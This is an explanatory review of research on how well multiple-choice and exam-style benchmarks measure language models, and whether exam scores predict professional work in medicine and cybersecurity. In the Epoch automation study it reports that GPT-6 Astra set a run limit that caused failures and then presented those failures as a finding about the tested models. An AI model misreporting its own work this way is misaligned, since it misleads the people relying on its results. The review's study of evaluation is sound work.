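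Negative marking does not change the ranking if every model answers every question, because the penalty then adjusts all the scores by the same formula. It adds information only when models leave questions blank, which benchmarks seldom allow.

Asking for a probability for every choice gives more information. The Brier score, a common way to mark these probabilities, adds up the squared differences between each stated probability and the truth (1 for the right choice, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The table shows four possible replies to the gout item.

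| Gout | Septic arthritis | Rheumatoid arthritis | Osteoarthritis | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1.92 |

Ordinary marking would give the first two replies the same score, although a doctor could rely on only one of them. It would also give the last reply the same score as a hesitant wrong answer.

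Under a third rule, elimination scoring, the test-taker crosses out wrong choices until they are unsure which to remove next. This gives partial credit to someone who can rule out osteoarthritis but can't decide between gout and septic arthritis.

These rules reduce the reward for luck, but they don't remove cues. The longest choice was correct 39% of the time on the Spanish medical exam, so a model that always picked it would still gain points under the traditional penalty. Under the Brier score, it would score best by stating about 39% confidence, which would at least show how little it knew. The rules also depend on models reporting their confidence accurately, and Balepur and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can change a lot with the prompt's wording.

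### Private questions

A private test keeps its questions away from developers so nobody can train a model on them. For the largest example, *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, selected 20,000 with the help of language models, and reworded them. They published half as a practice set and kept the other half secret. If a model later does much better on the public half than on the private half, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions. When the benchmark came out, the gap was small for every model.

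GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the private test and 88.0% on the original MMLU. Zhao and colleagues made three changes to the questions in both benchmarks and tested the model after each one, and the results help explain the difference.

| Version of the questions | GPT-4o on MMLU (%) | GPT-4o on MMLU-CF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Stems reworded | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Choices also reordered | 85.0 | 77.9 |
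| "None of the other choices" also replaces one choice in about half the questions | 79.8 | 73.4 |

More than half of the 14.6-point difference existed before any of the changes. Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen harder questions than MMLU's, which probably explains much of that initial gap. Another 4.5 points came from adding "none of the other choices", which they acknowledge makes questions harder.

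Rewording and reordering are better tests of memory because they should hardly affect a question's difficulty. Together they lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions. The drop was larger on MMLU than on the new questions by about 1 point for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and by 1.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Remembering the exact form of MMLU questions therefore seems to have added very little to these scores, though a model could still recognise a reworded question.

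Because the test questions in MMLU-CF are hidden, outsiders can't check them for wrong answer keys and have to ask Microsoft to test their models. A company whose model runs only on its own servers still receives the questions during the test. Models may also have been trained on the original questions, which Zhao and colleagues took from public websites. The CF stands for "contamination-free", which is therefore too strong a claim.

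### Newly written questions

Brand-new questions don't need to be secret, since no model can have memorised them. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write 150 questions a day from that day's BBC reports, 2,100 in total.

But new questions don't prevent informed guessing. With web search turned off, the chatbots still scored between 51% and 61% on five-choice questions, where random guessing would score 20%. Some questions asked for older background facts, and for the rest the chatbots could often identify the most plausible choice.

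A model that writes the test questions may also have an advantage in answering them. Gemini 3 Flash came first in the main test with 95.6%, ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%, but Suzgun and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small lead because Gemini was answering its own questions.

Zhao and colleagues object that regularly updated tests are expensive, since researchers have to retest every model, and that the difficulty can change between editions. Balepur and colleagues suggest working with exam boards and quiz organisations, which write new questions anyway. This seems practical for professional exams, as the new Spanish exams of January 2026 showed.

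### Writing better questions

*BenchMarker* checks questions against a list of 19 writing rules that educators have used for about twenty years. The rules include stating the problem before the answer options, avoiding vague words such as "mostly", making every wrong option plausible, and having only one correct answer. A language model checks each question against one rule at a time, using three examples that break the rule and three that follow it.

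The rules also discourage "none of the above", an option other researchers add to make guessing harder. A benchmark that adds it will therefore do worse when judged by these rules.

The checks are only moderately reliable. Balepur and colleagues compared them with human labels on questions from student exams, where people had found a fault in about 7% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best checkers, was wrong 14% of the time, so most of the faults it reported must have been false alarms. A program that never reported a fault would have been right more often, but it would have found none of the faulty questions. The researchers advise against relying on the tool without human review.

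Subject to that caution, the tool flagged 64% of MMLU questions, 25% of SAT questions, and every HellaSwag question for breaking at least two rules. Educators consider a question with two or more faults unacceptable. In the benchmarks built from student exams, the most common fault was an unfocused stem, and implausible distractors were also among the top three.

Badly written questions tend to lower scores. Ten models averaged 77% on the MMLU questions with two or more faults and 83% on the rest. Fixing the faulty questions would make the test fairer and easier to interpret, but it would probably raise scores that critics already consider too high.

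### Repairs that add new faults

MMLU-Pro has more choices per question than MMLU and is harder, as its developers intended. The same ten models averaged 63% on MMLU-Pro and 79% on MMLU. But the share of questions with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question is about how an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The recorded answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a distractor. Models split between these two equivalent answers, which lowered accuracy for a reason unrelated to physics.

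The distractors that models wrote for MMLU-Pro may be no worse individually than the ones in MMLU. A question with nine distractors instead of three has three times as many chances to contain a bad one. If each distractor were as likely to be faulty as in MMLU, about 20% of the longer lists would contain an implausible distractor and about 27% would contain an extra correct answer. Both figures are slightly higher than the ones *BenchMarker* reports for MMLU-Pro. So the length of the list may be as much of a problem as who wrote it, and human writers might have had similar trouble producing nine good distractors.

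Other repairs have left the cues in place or made them stronger:

- GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up selection of HellaSwag questions. The share with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%. Chandak and colleagues' classifier, which sees only the choices, got 93% right, up from 87% on HellaSwag.
- TruthfulQA got a new version after two researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. The new version has only two choices per question, so no choice can be the odd one out. The classifier still got 83% right, where chance is 50%.
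- Language models can't yet be trusted to fix the writing. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA questions with a list of their faults and asked for corrected versions. The share with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

Filtering out the questions that one model can answer from the choices alone may also leave questions that a stronger model can answer that way. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines 400 legal questions that had passed such a filter. Given only the choices, DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.1% and Amazon's Nova Pro scored 25.5%, both close to chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 52.4%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 1,300 tokens per question and gained nothing from it. GPT-5.6 may have inferred many of the missing questions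 from the choices, so its score doesn't mean that half of the 400 questions have shortcuts.

### Whether the ranking survives

For several of these repairs, researchers ranked the same models before and after the change, which also tests whether exam benchmarks rank models correctly, as their defenders claim.

| Study | Change | Models | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Removed questions found online | 10 | None |
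| Balepur and colleagues | Removed questions with shortcuts | 10 | None |
| Balepur and colleagues | Removed questions with two or more writing faults | 10 | Shifts of up to two places |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Hid the choices | 6 | None |
| Chandak and colleagues | Hid the choices | 17 | Significant changes |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Hid the choices | 12 | Shifts of up to three places |
| Zhao and colleagues | Used new and altered questions | 50 | Shifts of up to seven places |

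These results conflict less than they seem to. Removing contaminated questions or shortcuts still leaves the answer choices in the test. A model that is unusually good at comparing choices keeps that advantage, so a ranking that stays the same after these repairs could still change if the choices were removed.

Removing badly written questions changed the order of the top models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Random samples of the same size produced smaller changes, so the writing faults probably had some effect. But the top three models were less than one point apart on the remaining questions, so their order means little.

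The gaps between models also matter in the other comparisons. The news chatbots ranged from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main test, and the weakest one lost the most points without the answer choices, which widened the gap. On Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the top five models kept their places from MMLU, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order), although Zhao and colleagues say the ranking changed considerably. The largest shifts came in the middle of the list, where ten models scored within about six points of each other on MMLU. Some of the MMLU scores also came from a different version of the test or a different prompt, which could have moved a model by several places.

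Differences in training are a more important reason for the changes that Chandak and colleagues found when they hid the choices. The models that rose were small commercial ones tuned for conversation, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those that fell included open models such as Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The news study compared only commercial chatbots, so its models varied less in training. Its chatbots also had to find the right article with or without the choices, and failures to find it caused more than 70% of the errors in the main test.

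Liu and colleagues wrote each question in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open. GLM4 9B, a small open model, could answer only 12.1% of the questions in all four. Extra training on multiple-choice questions mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy and left this figure almost unchanged, while training on all four formats raised it to 19.6%. A developer who trains a model mostly on multiple-choice questions can therefore raise its exam ranking without making its knowledge much more usable in other formats.

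The news study also had only 150 questions per model for this comparison, and 100 for Gemini 3 Pro. That is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank two that are nearly equal.

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical results, the four best models kept the same order when the answer choices were removed, but MedGemma 27B fell from fifth place to eighth and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. MedGemma led GPT-OSS by nearly 9 points with the choices and trailed it by about 1 point without them.

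## Whether exam scores predict professional work

Even a model that gives the right diagnosis without seeing the answer choices has only answered an exam question, while a hospital wants to know how well the model would deal with patients. The most direct check would be to give the same models an exam and some real work, and see whether those with higher exam scores also do better work. Most of the evidence is less direct, because researchers test models on something that resembles work and then compare the results with exam scores from elsewhere.

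### Why the same score can mean different things

A medical licensing exam needn't check whether a candidate can find out which pills a confused patient has been taking, because medical students learn that on the wards. A language model hasn't had that training, so its exam score is much weaker evidence of such skills.

Researchers can look for differences in skills between people and models by comparing which questions each tends to get wrong. If a model answered questions as a better-informed doctor would, it would tend to fail on the questions that most doctors fail. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón made this comparison with 828 questions from Spain's January 2026 specialist-training exams. For each question, they measured how often human candidates answered correctly and how often twelve model configurations did. The correlation between the two rates was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34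 to 0.45).

The correlation could not have been close to 1, because all twelve configurations answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, and those questions tied as the easiest. A fairer standard is the correlation of 0.63 from a simulation of models with human weaknesses and a uniform advantage. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two rankings have in common, which was about 16% for the real models and 40% in the simulation.

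Difficulty with images may explain some of the mismatch. Even when the models received the images, their odds of answering correctly were a third as high on image questions as on the others. The models were less unusual in which wrong answers they chose, picking the one most popular with humans about as often as the plausibility of the distractors would predict.

The twelve configurations came from only two companies and answered each question once, so they give a rough measure of how hard each question is for models. The correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.40 across different sets of configurations.

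García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón conclude that people should be cautious about treating a model's score as the same evidence of competence as a person's. They don't conclude that the exams are unsuitable for people, or that the models would do badly in a clinic. A model whose weaknesses differ from a doctor's could be better or worse at the job. But exam boards choose questions to catch the weaknesses of human candidates, so the questions may miss a model's weaknesses.

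### From single questions to whole patients

A doctor usually has to make several decisions about the same patient. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) tests models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exams of 2017 to 2021. Each case describes a patient and asks two to four multiple-choice questions, for example about the diagnosis and then the treatment. A model solved a case only if it answered every question correctly.

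| Model | Questions correct (%) | Cases solved (%) | Cases solved if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 71.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

Cha and colleagues conclude that scores on single questions overestimate clinical ability. But the last column shows that the lower scores on cases are about what arithmetic alone would produce. A doctor or model that gets 90% of questions right, with independent errors, will get three in a row right only 73% of the time. The result shows that a score of 90% can mean a mistake with one patient in five, but not that models have trouble connecting the steps of a case.

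The study couldn't have detected such trouble, because the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. In most cases, later questions referred to facts or decisions from earlier ones. A model that had misdiagnosed the patient could therefore work from the right diagnosis when the next question mentioned it, whereas in a clinic it might have gone on to treat the wrong disease.

Exam questions also give the model all the facts it needs, while a doctor has to ask for them. The CRAFT-MD test framework turns written cases into conversations with a simulated patient. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* describes an independent trial of CRAFT-MD on neurosurgery board questions, in which the simulated patients could have different levels of consciousness. Diagnostic accuracy was lower in the conversations than on the written cases.

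*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations with simulated patients. The 19-point drop suggests that a good part of the exam score depended on someone else having collected and selected the facts. But people also find it harder to diagnose a patient when they have to ask for the information, and neither figure comes with a score for doctors. Simulated patients may also answer more clearly, or more oddly, than real ones.

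### Grading medical replies with a rubric

Many medical requests have no single right answer, so researchers grade the replies against a rubric, a list of what a good reply should do. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 simulated conversations, and 262 physicians from 26 specialties developed its criteria. For a man with a painful toe, the criteria might include asking about fever and explaining when to go to hospital. The best score Gong and colleagues report is 60%, from 2025.

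In a review of 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025, leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but 45% to 69% on tests based on clinical practice. The review concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness."

The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the percentages measure different things. An exam score counts correct answers, while a rubric score depends on how many of the physicians' criteria a reply satisfies. A reply can be safe and useful without satisfying all of them. Gong and colleagues didn't combine the results statistically because the benchmarks' methods and measures differed too much. To show that exams overstate what models can do compared with doctors, researchers would need evidence that doctors with similar exam scores do much better than the models on the same practical tests.

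Today's models would probably score higher on the practical tests, as most of these figures are more than a year old. This research also rarely uses data from real patient care. In a review of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine, cited by Gong and colleagues, only 5% did.

### When people work with a model

A model can answer correctly and still fail to help the person using it. Gong and colleagues cite randomised trials in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about clinical cases than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone was better at diagnosis than the doctors. Any test of the model alone, whether an exam or a simulated consultation, would have overestimated how much GPT-4 helped the doctors.

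*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) similarly found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Laboratory work requires manual skill and practical judgement, which a written exam can't measure.

A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean the models had no effect. If it had compared two equal groups and 30% of the people without a model had finished the tasks, about 46% of those with a model would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. The models were also at least six months old when the results came out, and newer ones may be more helpful. Trials like this measure what exams leave out, but they take so long that many users have usually replaced the models by the time the results are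 published.

### Investigating a cyberattack

Cybersecurity tests vary in how closely they resemble real work. CTIBench covers cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. Some of its questions are multiple choice. Others ask the model to identify the type of weakness behind a software flaw, rate the flaw's severity, or name the group behind an attack.

Some CTIBench questions require little more than recall. One sample question on Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page asks for the catalogue number of the attack technique System Information Discovery. All five models tested got it wrong, but an analyst could look it up in seconds. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, about 62%, but all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

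*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses real work material but keeps the multiple-choice format. Researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike ran malicious programs on an isolated computer and logged what the programs did. Models then answered 609 questions about the logs and scored between 23% and 34%. On questions about threat reports, models that could read images of the pages scored between 43% and 53%.

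Those scores are very low partly because the marking is strict. A question about a log can have up to ten answer choices, several of them correct, and the model gets the point only if it selects exactly the right set. A model that judged each of ten choices correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 35% of the time. Random guessing would score about 0.6%, according to SentinelLABS, so the models were clearly getting some information from the logs.

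*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real work by having models investigate cyberattacks. The evidence comes from simulations of eight known attacks on a fictional company, whose computers recorded events in 57 database tables. The model starts with a security alert and a question, such as which account an attacker used. It then has up to 25 steps to work out how the tables are organised, write database queries, and follow the evidence from one table to the next.

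A correct final answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 for containing the finding from the last step before the solution, 0.16 for one from the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o averaged 0.293.

Models can earn partial credit on a case, so Claude Opus 4.5's average of 0.606 doesn't mean that it solved 61% of them. A model that solved half the cases and earned 0.4 on half of the rest would average 0.6. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and scores were rising quickly. The best average was 0.368 in the version of the study that SentinelLABS reviewed.

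These results suggest that security knowledge isn't enough to investigate an attack. Keppler and colleagues found perfect or nearly perfect scores on two general security exams among leading models of 2025. At that time, the best model at investigating attacks still failed a large share of its cases. Part of the difficulty was technical. Models whose database queries worked more often tended to earn a higher average reward, with a correlation of 0.86. Analysts need to write such queries too, but a multiple-choice exam about attackers doesn't test that skill.

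### Real professional tasks in 2026

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of professional work, and it has no answer choices. It contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from more than 250 experts. Most are projects that the experts had already completed. One suitable task would be to take a running cheetah from one video and put it into a video of a race. The model works as an agent, so it can operate a computer and its programs. In most cases, a script then compares the finished files with the expert's version.

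The best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. On the easiest of three levels, it got full marks on 38.1% of the tasks but averaged 64.7% with partial credit. It completed none of the tasks on the hardest level. These tests date from June, before the current leading models came out.

Sun and colleagues also found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute these failures to a lack of specialist knowledge, since the agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the software a professional would have chosen. Models can evidently know a lot about a profession without knowing how its members do a particular job.

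In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks based on the work of their research group, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

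But Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

Other results from late 2026 are more favourable. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which models handled changing responsibilities over a simulated nine-hour day while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use in which each task took the model about 40 minutes.

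Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and reviewed it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick (2026) judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He still finds important gaps, and notes that most jobs also involve other kinds of task. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it is consistent with Epoch's finding that the best models meet most of the criteria for an employee's work and still need someone to check the result.

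### Whether higher exam scores go with better work

None of these studies reports how closely models' exam scores correlate with their scores on work tasks. Across a wide range of models, the correlation would almost certainly be high, because newer and larger models tend to do better at both. That wouldn't prove that exam scores help in choosing between models of similar age and size.

A hospital usually has to choose between current models with similar exam scores. The four leading models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study had overlapping margins of error on all four medical benchmarks, so their scores were little help in predicting which would do better work. Tests of work can separate models more clearly. On ORGWorld, the second-best model completed 55.4% of the simulated days, 14 percentage points less than the best, Claude Fable 5.2, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. It's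 unclear how well exam scores would have predicted those differences, because EconoTimes doesn't compare them with the ORGWorld results.

The closest comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks but isn't a professional exam. Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two models tied on Epoch's work tasks. These results are consistent with the index predicting performance on professional work, but two models are far too few to establish that it does.

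If exam scores predict professional work at all, they probably do so better within a subject than across subjects. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on their benchmark of professional tasks but did badly at software engineering.

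Results at work also depend on the software that runs the model. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in another program, OpenClaw. No exam score for GPT-5.4 could have predicted both results. This is an extreme case. Among well-designed programs, the choice of model affected scores about three times as much as the choice of program.

Instructions can have a large effect too. In Wu and colleagues' simulated investigations, GPT-4o's average rose from 0.26 to 0.39 when the researchers gave it examples and rules drawn from earlier cases. An employer who gives a model good examples and rules may get much better work from it than its exam score or first attempt would suggest.

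To find out whether exam scores predict professional work, researchers would need to test many models from the same period on an exam and on work tasks from the same profession, using the same software. They could then check whether exam scores still predicted the quality of the work after accounting for each model's age and general ability.

### Weaknesses of tests that resemble work

Low scores on tests of professional work can be as misleading as high scores on exams. The best models scored 65% on Epoch's tasks in October and 69.6% on ORGWorld in a report from early December. Between those dates, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12% on its own benchmark. Differences this large reflect how the tests were designed more than what the models can do.

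One reason is that researchers often select tasks because models fail them. *OccuBench* (2026), which covers 100 professional scenarios, kept each task at the difficulty level where models succeeded least often, in order to separate the models better. It also removed tasks that the models always or never solved. Epoch lowered later scores in the same way when it removed the chart task. Although easy questions can inflate an exam score, a benchmark stripped of easy tasks can make a model look less useful than it is.

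Tests of professional work are also slow and expensive. One attempt at a task in Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average and takes tens of minutes to several hours. Running Claude Fable 5 on the public tasks cost about $2,400. Researchers therefore tend to use few tasks and seldom repeat them.

Small samples leave wide margins of error. GPT-5.5's score of 24.0% on about 150 tasks has a margin of roughly 7 points either way, so its lead over Claude Fable 5, which scored 22.0%, could be due to chance. *SQBench* (2026) has 60 tasks at its L3 level, five for each combination of four industries and three types of work. Its developers warn against drawing general conclusions about which industries are harder. Wu and colleagues have 589 test questions, but all concern the same eight attacks, and one attack accounts for only 11.

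Marking can be too strict. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a customer-support test that compares the final state of a database with the expected one. An agent fails if it makes the right decision but records it in a nonstandard way. *JobBench* (2026) marks 130 tasks from 35 occupations against 4,631 criteria, but awards credit only if every step in a chain is correct. The best score in May 2026 was 45.9. Strict marking makes sense when one mistake would ruin the work, but it gives no credit for a draft that a colleague could correct in a minute.

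Using a language model as the judge avoids some of this rigidity but introduces other errors. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the investigations and checked its decisions by hand. SentinelLABS points out that in many security benchmarks, the same company made the judge and some of the models being tested. If the judge's instructions are public, a developer can also train a model to get high scores from it.

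Human judges are slower and cost more, but they can compare a model directly with a professional. According to *ShellBench* (2026), GDPval does this for 44 occupations by having experts choose between two pieces of work without knowing which a model produced. Agents' Last Exam has no such comparison. Its experts had completed their projects, often over days or weeks, while the agents had at most five hours. Few attempts ran out of time, but nobody measured how many tasks another expert would have completed under the same conditions.

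The settings are also artificial. Alpine Ski House has tidy records and security software that has already flagged suspicious events. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed those alerts, and rose to 0.459 when they left only the alerts. A real company may have missing records, badly configured sensors and several incidents at once. SentinelLABS adds that none of the security benchmarks it reviewed measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack, which is what a security team most needs to improve.
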